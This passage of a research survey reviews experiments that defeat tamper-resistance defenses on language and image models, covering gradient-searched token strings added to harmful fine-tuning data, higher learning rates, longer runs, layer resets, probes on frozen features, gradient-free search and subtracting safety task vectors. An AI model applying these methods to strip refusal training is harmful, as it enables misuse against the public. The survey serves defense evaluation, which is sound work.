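A defense called MIMA, which protects several styles at once, did worse than either. Its average protection over four groups of artists fell from 20.8% to 8.2% with the new captions, and to −5.3% with the tenfold learning rate. At that learning rate, the attacker imitated every artist more closely with the defended model than with the undefended one.

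### Fine-tuning data built against a language model

Li and colleagues also applied CLAMP to three small language models that already refused harmful requests. The attacker fine-tuned each one on 238 harmful requests with answers, and two classifiers judged the replies to 358 other requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the defended models gave harmful answers between 0.56% and 4.81% of the time. The attacker then used the defended model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that made it more likely to comply, and added this string to the requests in the training data. After fine-tuning on the altered data, the models gave harmful answers between 59.84% and 82.34% of the time.

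A control experiment tested whether any added text would work by replacing the string from the gradient search with the best of 128,000 random strings. This lowered the harmful rate by 45 to 67 percentage points.

The altered data also made the attack much stronger against the undefended models, so these numbers are weaker evidence about the defense than they seem. For one of the three models, the published ratios imply that the undefended version was harmful only about 6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, by one classifier's count. With the altered data, the rate was 57.8% for the undefended model and 59.8% for the defended one. CLAMP had therefore looked good partly because the ordinary attack was weak, and it gave no protection against the strong one. The harmful rate does not measure how much of their general abilities the models kept, so it is unclear how useful they would be to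 an attacker.

### Training for longer

The length of the run is perhaps the easiest setting to change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised people testing defenses against adversarial examples to check that doubling the number of attack steps does not make the attack more successful. Zloczower and colleagues applied this advice to fine-tuning. They built six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a form of unlearning that trains under small weight changes) into each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, which gives the 72 runs mentioned earlier.

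Every run made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful questions and answers. At 21 points during training, the evaluators measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT on 1,000 held-out requests and general capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

Harmfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose in every defended run. The average rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1, three epochs at the highest learning rate removed almost all of the defenses' effect. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

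Much of this did not need the extra training. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the data, during the same part of training as in the undefended model. Those runs mainly show that the defense gave little delay from the start, rather than that a strong defense wore down.

The attacker also needs a capable model, so the table gives both measures for four runs at the highest learning rate.

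| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Not stated | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | At most 0.069 | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright, because the attacked model was more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy the model, but the attacked model kept most of its capability. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to succeeding. The attacked model's final capability score of 0.255 is about what guessing gives on four-option questions, although the attacker could have stopped training earlier and kept a more capable model.

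VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern, at all three learning rates. But the defended model was much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. A model that has lost so much capability may be hard to train for any purpose, so these runs don't show whether VAA specifically resists harmful training. Zloczower and colleagues also say that VAA might fail in a longer attack.

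The 72 runs are also not fully independent evidence. They all share one dataset, one objective and one random seed, and each defended model appears three times. Given the results of Qi and colleagues, using a single seed is a real weakness, especially for a success such as VAA's. It matters less for the overall pattern, which holds across four models and six defenses.

Zloczower and colleagues also built the defended models themselves, mostly from the original code. They converted the unlearning method from removing biology knowledge to preserving refusals, so it may have failed partly because it was designed for a different task. They chose the configurations of four defenses using the same 600 questions that later measured capability, which makes those scores a less independent check. RepNoise, TAR and SEAM were not among the six, so the study does not show how they would perform in a run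 of this length.

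## Experiments that replace layers or train new parts on frozen features

An attacker who raises the learning rate or trains for longer is still training the network as the defender released it. An attacker can also overwrite a layer with random numbers and retrain it, insert a new trainable module, or leave the network unchanged and train a small new model on its internal activations, also called features. Each of these operations gets around some parts of a defense and leaves others in place.

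### What each operation bypasses and inherits

Suppose a defender has altered only the middle layer of a three-layer network. Resetting that layer to random values erases everything the defender stored in its weights, such as a flat starting point or enlarged singular values. It also erases the useful features the layer had learned, which the attacker then has to restore by training. The reset doesn't change the other two layers, so a defense in those layers would survive.

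An inserted module has its own weights, so an attacker can train it without changing the original ones. This helps against a defense that makes the original weights hard or damaging to change, but the module still depends on the layers around it. Suppose the first layer outputs the numbers 3 and 5, and the defended layer passes on only the 3. A module placed after the defended layer never receives the 5, but a module that runs alongside that layer receives both numbers. LoRA's additions run alongside the original matrices in this way. The gradients that train the module must still pass back through the later layers, and if those layers block them, the attacker cannot train the module.

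Training a new model on frozen features bypasses every layer after the point where the features are read. Researchers call the new model a head or a probe, and a linear probe only takes weighted sums of the features. Freezing the original weights also disables any mechanism that acts when they change, so SEAM, for example, cannot make a frozen model collapse. But the probe has to use the features as the defender left them, and if they contain no information about the right answer, no probe can do better than guessing. Most probes also only classify or score, so an attacker who wants written answers would need a new part that can generate text, which is much harder to train.

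### Recovering a task from an output of zero

The experiment on Pythia-160M with a scaled classifier, described earlier for its effect on recovery time, also shows how little a model's output may reveal about its frozen features. In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues computed

z = A(sBh)

where h is the frozen model's final activations on a news article, A and B are matrices, and s is the scale factor. Another matrix, C, turns z into scores for the four topics. They first trained this classifier normally for 1,000 steps and then set A to zero. Now z is zero for every article, so it carries no information about the topic, and anyone who sees only z has to guess.

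The attacker trains A and leaves everything else frozen. The scale factor enters twice: a smaller s shrinks the gradient on A, and it also shrinks the effect of any change in A. Writing Ã for sA, each update with learning rate η becomes

new Ã = Ã − ηs² × (gradient with respect to Ã)

This explains why dividing the learning rate by s² removes the delay.

After 500 updates, the classifier's accuracy on new articles was 85.3% at s = 1 and 83.1% at s = 0.02, but it was 66.0% at s = 0.015 and 26.5%, close to guessing, at s = 0.005. The released output was equally uninformative at every value of s.

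The recovery after a single update at s = 1 overstates how easily an outsider could recover the task, because B and C kept what they had learned from the labeled articles. An attacker who had only the Pythia model would have to train B and C too. News topics are also easy to learn for a model pretrained on general text. The construction does show that a task can be recovered very quickly even when the output contains no information about it.

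How well frozen features support a task can also depend on when the model learned the task. In another Pythia-160M experiment, Rosati and colleagues inserted a block of training on news topics at different points in a long run on ordinary web text. They froze the body of the model and trained only a linear head. Recovery was much faster when the block came near the end of the run, which suggests that training on unrelated text after an earlier block had made the features less useful for the task.

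### When a probe fails but retraining works

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model resists training. Rosati and colleagues scrubbed an ability from BERT-Tiny, a small language model, and then trained new probes on it. They measured how much each probe could learn about a two-way choice, on a scale where perfect prediction scores about 0.69. Scrubbing cut the last layer's score from 0.457 to 0.115, below the 0.140 of a randomly initialized network.

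By this measure, the last layer appeared to retain none of the ability. But when all the weights were trained, the scrubbed model recovered the ability within a few hundred steps, while the random network had not learned it after 1,000. General pretraining may explain much of the difference, since the pretrained model that had never learned the task was even faster than the scrubbed one. The probes were also simple, and a more complex probe might have found more. Still, an evaluator who used only probes on frozen features would have overrated this defense.

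Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, found a similar gap in ordinary BERT, which has 12 layers. Probes on the first six layers performed near chance on three language tasks. But results improved greatly when they kept the weights of those layers, reset the rest, and fine-tuned the whole network. Early layers can therefore be a useful starting point for training even when a probe cannot extract the answer from them.

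### What a reset throws away

The same BERT experiments give the best general evidence on how much resetting layers reduces performance. Tamkin and colleagues reset all layers above a chosen point and fine-tuned the whole model on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

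With more data, most of the benefit of pretraining came from the early layers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network with a large dataset can learn substitutes for its middle and later layers, while one with a small dataset must rely on what those layers already do. The effect also varied by task; for question answering, nearly all the benefit was in the first four layers, but resetting middle layers badly hurt sentiment classification. Shuffling the layers without changing their weights reduced average performance to little better than that of a randomly initialized network. The layers had learned to work together, so resetting some can also make the others less useful.

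These results suggest that an attacker with plenty of data could replace late layers with a modest loss in performance, but would lose more by replacing early ones. RepNoise's protection depended on changes to the early layers, so resetting them to remove it may do substantial damage to the model's performance. But these tests only required BERT to choose between two labels. Writing coherent text depends on more of what the model learned in pretraining, so a reset would probably harm a modern chatbot more.

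A layer's weights can also be negated instead of replaced with random numbers. To remove one participant's data from a model that many participants had trained together, Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues (2025), in *NoT*, multiplied the weights of a layer, usually the first, by −1 and then fine-tuned the model on the data they wanted to keep. They chose negation because randomized weights may require intensive fine-tuning to repair. Their method relies on the fine-tuning to restore only what its data support. This would also help an attacker, whose data would not support relearning a defense.

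Earlier attacks on watermarks also reset and retrained layers. Watermarks are hidden behaviors that developers train into a network to prove ownership, and there too the attacker has to remove them without losing the abilities that made the network worth stealing.

### A defense designed to slow linear probes

Condition-number immunization is designed to defend against training on frozen features. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who trains a linear probe by gradient descent. The defender reshapes the features so that the loss has very uneven curvature on the harmful task but not on a benign one.

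In the simplest version, a matrix θ turns the inputs into features. If K summarizes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, the curvature that the probe's training faces is

H = θᵀKθ

Suppose the inputs have two directions. The harmful data have variances of 4 and 1 along them, and the benign data have variances of 1 and 4, so both tasks start with a condition number of 4. If θ doubles the first direction, the curvature along it quadruples in both tasks, giving curvatures of 16 and 1 for the harmful task and 4 and 4 for the benign task. With a learning rate of one over the largest curvature, the harmful task now takes 36 steps to cut the error in the slower direction to a tenth, up from about 8. The benign task now takes one step.

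This works because the two kinds of data vary in different directions. Zheng and colleagues note that no θ could slow one task and speed up the other if both kinds of data had the same main directions.

On a dataset of house prices, their method raised the condition number of the "harmful" task, predicting the sale price, about 19-fold and reduced that of the benign task, predicting the lot size, to about a twentieth of its original value. The harmful task still trained more slowly when the attacker could use the best step size at every update. The effect was smaller on image networks. For a ResNet-18 classifier defended against identifying car models, the harmful task's condition number rose 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the original ImageNet task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. A vision transformer did better, with a 7.9-fold rise and slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. The theory covers only linear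 features, so the results on deep networks are empirical.

Even in the linear case, the defense cannot make the best possible probe for the harmful task any worse, because θ must be invertible to preserve the benign task. In the example, an attacker can undo the defense by halving the first feature. They could also skip gradient descent and use standard formulas to compute the best linear probe for a squared loss directly.

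### Changing the attacker's data and optimizer

Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested this defense on ResNet-18 with four image datasets (two of cars, one of food and one of flowers). The attacker froze the network and trained a linear probe on its 512 final features for 50 passes through the data, using the best learning rate for each dataset. The table uses the protection score from their tests on image generators, here computed from the probe's accuracy and averaged over five points during training.

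| Image collection | Original attack | Adam as the optimizer | Small image changes chosen with gradients | Defense built on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 21.0% | About 14.5% | −2.3% | 6.7% |
| Food-101 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% | Not reported |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 0.9% | −1.4% | −5.0% |
| VMMRdb-196 (cars) | 35.6% | 10.1% | 26.6% | 6.5% |

On food and flowers, the defense gave little protection even against the original attack. That attack reached 45.5% accuracy on food with the defended network and 47.7% with the undefended one. On flowers, the defended network had caught up by the end of training, reaching 78.7% compared with 78.1% for the undefended one. The linear theory predicts this for a defense that slows the probe without lowering the accuracy it can eventually reach.

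Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, which partly corrects for uneven curvature. With Adam, the probe on the defended network was more accurate in all four collections than the original attack had been on the undefended network. On VMMRdb-196, it averaged 15.6%, compared with 11.7% for the original attack. An attacker could more than offset the defense by changing one common setting, the optimizer, although the defense still gave some protection compared with an undefended network attacked with Adam.

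The attacker used the defended network's gradients to alter each pixel of the images by at most 1 of 255 brightness levels. This was meant to spread the features over more directions and make the trained probe more accurate on unaltered images. On Stanford Cars, the features effectively occupied about 2.0 directions in the undefended network and 1.5 in the defended one. The altered images raised the defended network's figure to 3.2. On VMMRdb-196, they only partly restored the number of directions, and most of the protection remained.

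The last column shows the effect of changing the defender's data instead. In the original test, the defender trained on the same images as the attacker. Li and colleagues then gave the defender synthetic images generated from the class names, which a real defender might have to use. Protection fell on all three collections they report, so some of the original protection depended on having the attacker's images.

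They also tested CLAMP, the defense against long fine-tuning runs, on the same kind of network. Raising the attacker's learning rate tenfold reduced CLAMP's protection from 38.1% to 23.2% on Stanford Cars and from 20.6% to 6.9% on flowers.

All of these probes use the network's final features. But Zheng and colleagues altered only the last two blocks of layers in ResNet-18, so an attacker with the weights could use the unaltered features from just before those blocks, or reset and retrain the blocks. Earlier features usually work less well for such tasks, and neither group reports how much accuracy the attacker would lose.

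BECON brought the condition-number idea to language models, but most of its benefit came from flattening the harmful loss. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a Llama-2 model on arithmetic problems mixed with harmful examples. The ordinary safety-trained version then gave harmful replies to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the harmful loss alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%. These attacks trained LoRA adapters, so they do not show how well BECON would resist a probe trained on frozen features.

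### Locks that anticipate new layers

Some defenders have included replaced layers in the attacks they train against. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists resetting the last layer or the last few layers among an attacker's normal choices. The SOPHON defense simulates two kinds of attacker, one starting from the whole released model and the other from everything except the final layer. Both then train all the weights with Adam. The defender alternates between adjusting the released weights so that these runs end with poor performance on a restricted task and training the model to preserve its performance on the original task.

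Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on classifiers and diffusion models, a type of image generator. They report that fine-tuning a protected model took about as many resources as training from scratch, or more, across three fine-tuning methods and five optimizers. If this holds against stronger attacks, it is close to the best any defense can do. But the simulated attackers discard only the final layer, and resetting more layers would remove more of the weights that SOPHON adjusted.

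*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) focuses on encoders, networks that turn an image into features for other people's classifiers. Earlier defenses made a network perform badly on a forbidden kind of image, but an attacker could get around them by training a new classifier head for a few rounds. The paper's method, EncoderLock, changes only weights that matter more for the forbidden images than for the permitted ones. It then repeatedly trains new heads on the forbidden images and adjusts the encoder to make those heads perform badly.

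EncoderLock aims to make the features themselves less useful, which addresses the main weakness of defenses that only slow a probe's training. The attacker it considers can choose any head, learning rate and optimizer, but cannot see or change the encoder's weights. This threat model suits a company that sells features over the internet. With open weights, an attacker could take features from an earlier layer or retrain the encoder, so success against new heads would not establish tamper resistance.

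### What remains untested on language models

Frozen features can support a task even when the developer has filtered that task's data out of pretraining. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Evo 2's frozen features still predicted the virulence of viruses, with a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measured values. That corresponds to at most about a fifth of the variation, so the signal was limited.

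In one study, fine-tuning Evo 2 on the genomes its filter had excluded improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so this result does not show that the filter failed.

Henderson and colleagues ran the closest test of a purpose-built defense in a language model. Some of their attackers froze parts of a defended, very small BERT model, but none reset its internal layers. The tests of RepNoise, TAR, SEAM and BECON described earlier used full fine-tuning or LoRA. LoRA trains one kind of added module, but these tests do not directly show whether resetting layers or training a new head on frozen features would defeat the defenses.

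## Experiments with search that uses no gradients

An attacker who resets a layer or adds a new module usually still trains it with gradients. Calculating a gradient takes a forward pass through the model to get the loss, then a backward pass through its layers. But an attacker can skip the backward pass by changing the weights at random, running the model again and checking whether the loss rose or fell. If a defense works only by making gradients unhelpful, this kind of search may get past it, as it did with some defenses against adversarial examples.

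### Estimating a slope from two losses

The two-point estimate starts by drawing a random number for every weight. These numbers form a vector z. The attacker measures the loss after adding a small multiple of z to the weights θ, and again after subtracting it:

estimate = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z

Here ε sets the size of the change. The attacker then takes an ordinary training step with this estimate in place of the gradient. This technique is called zeroth-order optimization because it uses values of the loss but no derivatives.

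In the one-weight example from the start, θ is 0 and the loss is ½(θ − 1)². With ε = 0.1 and z = 1, the two losses are 0.405 and 0.605, so the estimate is −0.2 / 0.2 = −1, which is the exact gradient.

The estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows. Suppose the model has a second weight that doesn't affect the loss, and z is (1, 1). The estimate is now (−1, −1), so the step moves the useless weight as far as the useful one. These errors cancel over many random draws, but in a single estimate with d weights, the error is typically √(d − 1) times as large as the useful part. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is a factor of about 84,000.

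### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies reduce this noise by combining many perturbed copies of the model. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analyze a version that draws N random vectors z₁ to z_N and gives each copy θ + σzᵢ a reward Rᵢ. The update is

new θ = θ + (α/N) × (s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + s_N z_N), where sᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

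Here σ is the size of the perturbations and α sets the step size. If two copies earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, their values of s are −1 and 1, so the update moves away from the first perturbation and toward the second. The reward can be any score a computer can calculate, including a grade for a written answer.

Averaging over N copies reduces the ratio of noise to useful movement to √((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the ratio is still about 15,000.

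### Why the noise does not ruin a pretrained model

Moving a weight in a useless direction costs nothing if the loss is flat in that direction. In the simplest case, where the rewards are exact and the perturbations are small, Dailey and colleagues' formula for the expected improvement from one update is approximately

α × (length of the gradient) − (α²/2N) × (total curvature)

The total curvature is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose the gradient has length 1, α is 0.01 and N is 30, so the first term is 0.01. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others are flat, the second term is less than 0.0002, and the update helps. If the billion others also had a curvature of 1, the second term would be about 1,700, and the update would ruin the model. Whether the update helps therefore depends much more on the number of curved directions than on the number of weights.

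Pretrained language models seem to resemble the favorable case. Liang and colleagues, cited in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), found that a small number of directions dominate the improvement during fine-tuning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning can work with very few trainable parameters. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's activations for every input. Average accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without tuning. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, they trained about 40,000 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

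Much of the ability was apparently already in the model and needed only a small change to bring it out. Such a change would not supply facts that the model never learned.

### Results on ordinary tasks

MeZO (2023) was the first method to fine-tune large language models with two-point estimates. It needs little more memory than running the model, because it stores no activations for a backward pass and regenerates each random vector from a seed. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared MeZO with full fine-tuning by the gradient-based optimizer AdamW on nine language tasks.

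| Model | Average score, untuned | MeZO | AdamW | Peak memory, MeZO | Peak memory, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.3 | 71.9 | 81.4 | 12.9 GiB | 50.9 GiB |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 84.5 | 88.4 | 16.5 GiB | 63.6 GiB |

MeZO achieved about 70% of AdamW's improvement on both models, but it ran for 10,000 updates, while AdamW needed at most 625. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, 10,000 updates would take about 3 hours on short film reviews and 18 hours on long passages, which is slow but affordable for a hobbyist.

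MeZO is also fragile. In *Sparse MeZO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that doubling a learning rate that worked made training diverge. An update estimated from 16 examples lowered the loss on those examples about 90% of the time, but on 16 other examples only about half the time. Later methods improved on MeZO by choosing the perturbations better. In *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to set the noise level for each block of weights. Their method reached a lower training loss than the best earlier zeroth-order method in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task.

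In 2025, Qiu and colleagues scaled evolution strategies to tune all the weights of large language models, using populations of only about 30 perturbed copies of the model. Yu and colleagues later used this method to train Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on 2,000 test puzzles rose from 29.15% to 58.70% after 200 updates. Each update tried 16 perturbed copies on 16 puzzles each, so the run needed only about 51,000 answers.

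Changing only one layer was nearly as good when Yu and colleagues searched layer 6, which gave 52.35% accuracy, but layer 0 gave only 35.25% and layer 34 only 32.00%. Early layers that produce unusually large activations seem to suit this kind of search because a small change there affects all later layers. With gradient training, the benefit varied much less between layers. A defender might therefore get more protection against gradient-free search by altering the most responsive layer, although an attacker could still try the others.

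Larger populations are also becoming practical. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. It builds each perturbation from two thin matrices, much as LoRA does. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations, and nearly as fast as running the model. With populations of up to about a million, they trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, which works poorly with normal gradient training.

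### Random guesses near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola used an even simpler method. They made thousands of perturbed copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on some training problems and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. With 2,000 perturbations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the method reached 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes on 200 GPUs, or about 11 GPU-hours. The fraction of perturbations that helped grew with model size. The method failed on a very small GPT-2 model and on models without pretraining.

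Some of the gain was only in formatting. On school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 19.0 percentage points from writing correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points from correcting wrong answers. The gain also depended on voting among 50 copies, since the single best copy did much worse than the group. An attacker would have to run all 50 or train one model to imitate them, which would normally require gradients.

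*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) offers another explanation for the results. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds fixed random numbers to the model's scores for each possible next token. Selecting the best versions and combining their answers by vote also improved performance substantially. Much of the benefit may therefore come from selection and voting, although the paper doesn't rule out that useful models exist close to the pretrained weights.

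Gröger and colleagues tested when random guessing finds such models. They tried 300 perturbations for each of nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language or persona, on the same 18 models. They also measured how far they could scale or rotate a behavior's learned vectors before losing half the gain, which shows how large a target the search has to hit. Guessing found an improvement that held up on new prompts 17% of the time in the quarter of cases with the widest targets, and never in the quarter with the narrowest. A defender could therefore make random guessing much less effective by narrowing the target.

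### Where the estimate stalls and selection works

The earlier toy model, with output abx and loss ½(ab − 1)², has zero gradient in both a and b at (0, 0), so gradient descent stalls there. Search with the two-point estimate stalls there too. The estimate compares the losses at (εz₁, εz₂) and (−εz₁, −εz₂), which are equal because ab is the same at both points, so the estimate is exactly zero for every z and ε.

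Keeping the best of several random perturbations does not stall. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) gives

½(0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.28

compared with 0.5 at the start. Moving to (0.5, −0.5) raises the loss to about 0.78, so the attacker discards that copy. Any modest change that gives a and b the same sign lowers the loss, and about half of all random changes do. With ten tries, the chance that none works is about 1 in 1,000. Once the model is at (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent works again.

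Evolution strategies can also escape by chance if their perturbations don't come in opposite pairs. Suppose the only two copies are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first has the lower loss, and the two differ only in b, so the update raises b and leaves a at 0. The loss is still 0.5, but the gradient with respect to a is no longer zero. With a very large population, the positive and negative perturbations would balance, and the average update would be zero.

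A small edit followed by gradient descent also works, which makes this escape less impressive. Escaping also gets harder when more weights have to change together. If the output were the product of ten weights that all started at zero, moving them all to 0.5 would lower the loss only from 0.5 to 0.499, an improvement that measurement noise could easily hide.

### What different obstructions do to the search

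Gradient-free search has its clearest advantage when the gradient is missing but the loss still responds to changes in the weights. Suppose a model rounds its only weight, θ, to the nearest whole number and outputs the result, and the correct answer is 1. At θ = 0, the gradient is zero because a tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value. But changing θ by 0.6 in either direction gives outputs of 1 and −1, with losses of 0 and 2, so the two-point estimate correctly indicates that increasing θ lowers the loss. With a change of 0.1, both outputs would still be 0, so the estimate would be zero too.

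A defense that blocks only the backward pass would have the same weakness. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defense that gates gradients in the backward pass, and tests it against fine-tuning with AdamW. If changing the weights still changes the result of the forward pass, the gate would not affect a search that only runs the model forward.

A gradient can also be small because the weights really have little effect. In the scaled classifier on Pythia-160M, for example, a small s shrinks the two-point estimate by the same factor as the gradient. Evolution strategies compensate by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which has an effect similar to raising the learning rate in gradient descent. This gives small differences in reward as much influence as large ones, but only while those differences are larger than the measurement noise.

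Misleading gradients are a problem for gradient descent when the slope at the released weights differs from the slope over a longer distance. For example, the loss

1 − θ + 0.1 sin(20θ)

falls overall as θ rises, but small ripples make its gradient at zero equal to +1. Gradient descent therefore starts in the wrong direction. A two-point estimate with a change of 0.5 gives about −1.1, which is right, while a change of 0.01 gives about +1 and makes the same mistake as the gradient.

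Dailey and colleagues found such ripples in the accuracy of a real language model. The model improved much less with smaller perturbations, even though more of the perturbed copies beat the original. With larger perturbations, the weighted average of the copies could improve on the original even when every copy was worse. Larger perturbations don't help when the gradient is accurate and the damage is real. If learning a harmful task degrades other abilities, as SEAM is designed to ensure, a search that rewards only harmfulness will degrade them too.

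Extreme curvature slows gradient-free search too. In the toy version of SpecDef, with c = 0.001 and m = 1,000, a random change of 0.1 in c moves the output by 100. The attacker has to use tiny perturbations, which barely change the model's other weights. The formula for evolution strategies suggests that many steep directions slow the search more than one does, because their curvatures add up. In gradient descent, only the steepest direction limits the learning rate.

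Setting the noise separately for each block, as Zhang and colleagues do, might help. But Rosati and colleagues enlarge only some directions within a matrix, so a single noise level for the whole matrix would still be too large for some directions or too small for others. As with gradient training, the attacker could instead leave the deformed layers unchanged.

Wide plateaus are the hardest case. If the loss is the same at every point the search tries, there is no basis for choosing one over another. The same is true if the attacker scores only compliance and every perturbed copy refuses every request. The attacker can try larger perturbations or a finer score, such as the probability of a harmful answer. But in a model with 7 billion weights, a random change that moves the model one unit in a particular useful direction typically moves it about 84,000 units in total. A change large enough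 to leave the plateau may therefore destroy the model's general abilities. How well selection works depends on how many directions lead off the plateau, which nobody seems to have measured for a defended model.

### Tests on defended models

No one appears to have published a test of gradient-free search against a tamper-resistant language model. The attacks Hossain and colleagues describe for TamperBench include several kinds of fine-tuning and an attack on embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text. The case for gradient-free attacks on defended models therefore rests on inference from toy models and benign tasks such as Countdown.

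The closest evidence comes from models with ordinary refusal training. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding random noise to such models' weights, without any search, can substantially weaken their refusals. This suggests that some refusals break easily, but the models had no special defense against tampering.

Liu and colleagues also use zeroth-order methods for defense. After ordinary safety training, they take a few two-point steps to lower the average safety loss over randomly perturbed copies of the model, mainly in the layers where noise does the most damage. They prove that one such step can make the model more robust to noise even where the ordinary gradient is zero.

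But a good average, like an average recovery time, can hide the rare successes that an attacker would keep. If 1 in 1,000 perturbed copies gives harmful answers and keeps its general abilities, an attacker who tries 5,000 copies has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

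## Experiments that transplant weights from undefended models

Random search depends on luck to find weights that restore a suppressed ability. If an undefended relative of the model is public, an attacker can copy weights from it instead. They can replace whole layers of the defended model, average the two models' weights, or add the difference between two other models' weights. None of these operations uses a gradient, so a plateau or extreme curvature does not slow them. But they work only if corresponding weights play the same role in both networks.

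### Adding and subtracting what fine-tuning changed

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, changed models' behavior without further training by adding or subtracting such vectors:

new θ = θ + λτ

Here λ sets the strength of the change. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of eight tasks. With the vectors for two tasks added, the original model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialized models. The model with all eight vectors added kept 91.2%.

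Subtracting the weight changes produced by fine-tuning can suppress the behavior that the fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, and perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the effect came from the direction of the weight changes.

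*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned variant. If safety training is the only difference between the safety-tuned model and its base, subtracting the whole vector gives exactly the base model, which anyone who can compute the vector already has.

Task vectors are more useful to an attacker if they work on other versions of a model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference in weights between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Accuracy on school math problems rose from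 56.6% to 79.8%, below the 86.5% of Meta's version.

### When two models' weights correspond

Adding weights one by one requires both models to have the same architecture, so that every matrix in one has a counterpart of the same shape in the other. But matching shapes are not enough. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on storing models compactly, found only minor differences between the Llama 3.1 8B base and three models fine-tuned from it, and much larger differences between that base and models from the Mistral 7B family.

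Separately trained networks can also arrange the same features differently. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the first responding to dates and the second to names. Another network may have them in the opposite order, so a change meant for the date neuron would alter the name neuron instead. Two networks' coordinates are aligned if each position has the same role in both. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are usually aligned, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little.

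In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) experimented with two CLIP image models pretrained on different datasets. They fine-tuned one to read house numbers and added the resulting weight changes, called a task vector, to the other, whose accuracy fell by 22 points from 46%. When they first aligned the vector with the second model by reordering its neurons and attention heads to match, adding it raised accuracy by 3.6 points. On satellite images, alignment turned a 7.6-point loss into a 5.0-point gain. Fine-tuning itself had produced accuracies well above 95% on these tasks, so alignment prevented the damage but did not transfer most of the ability.

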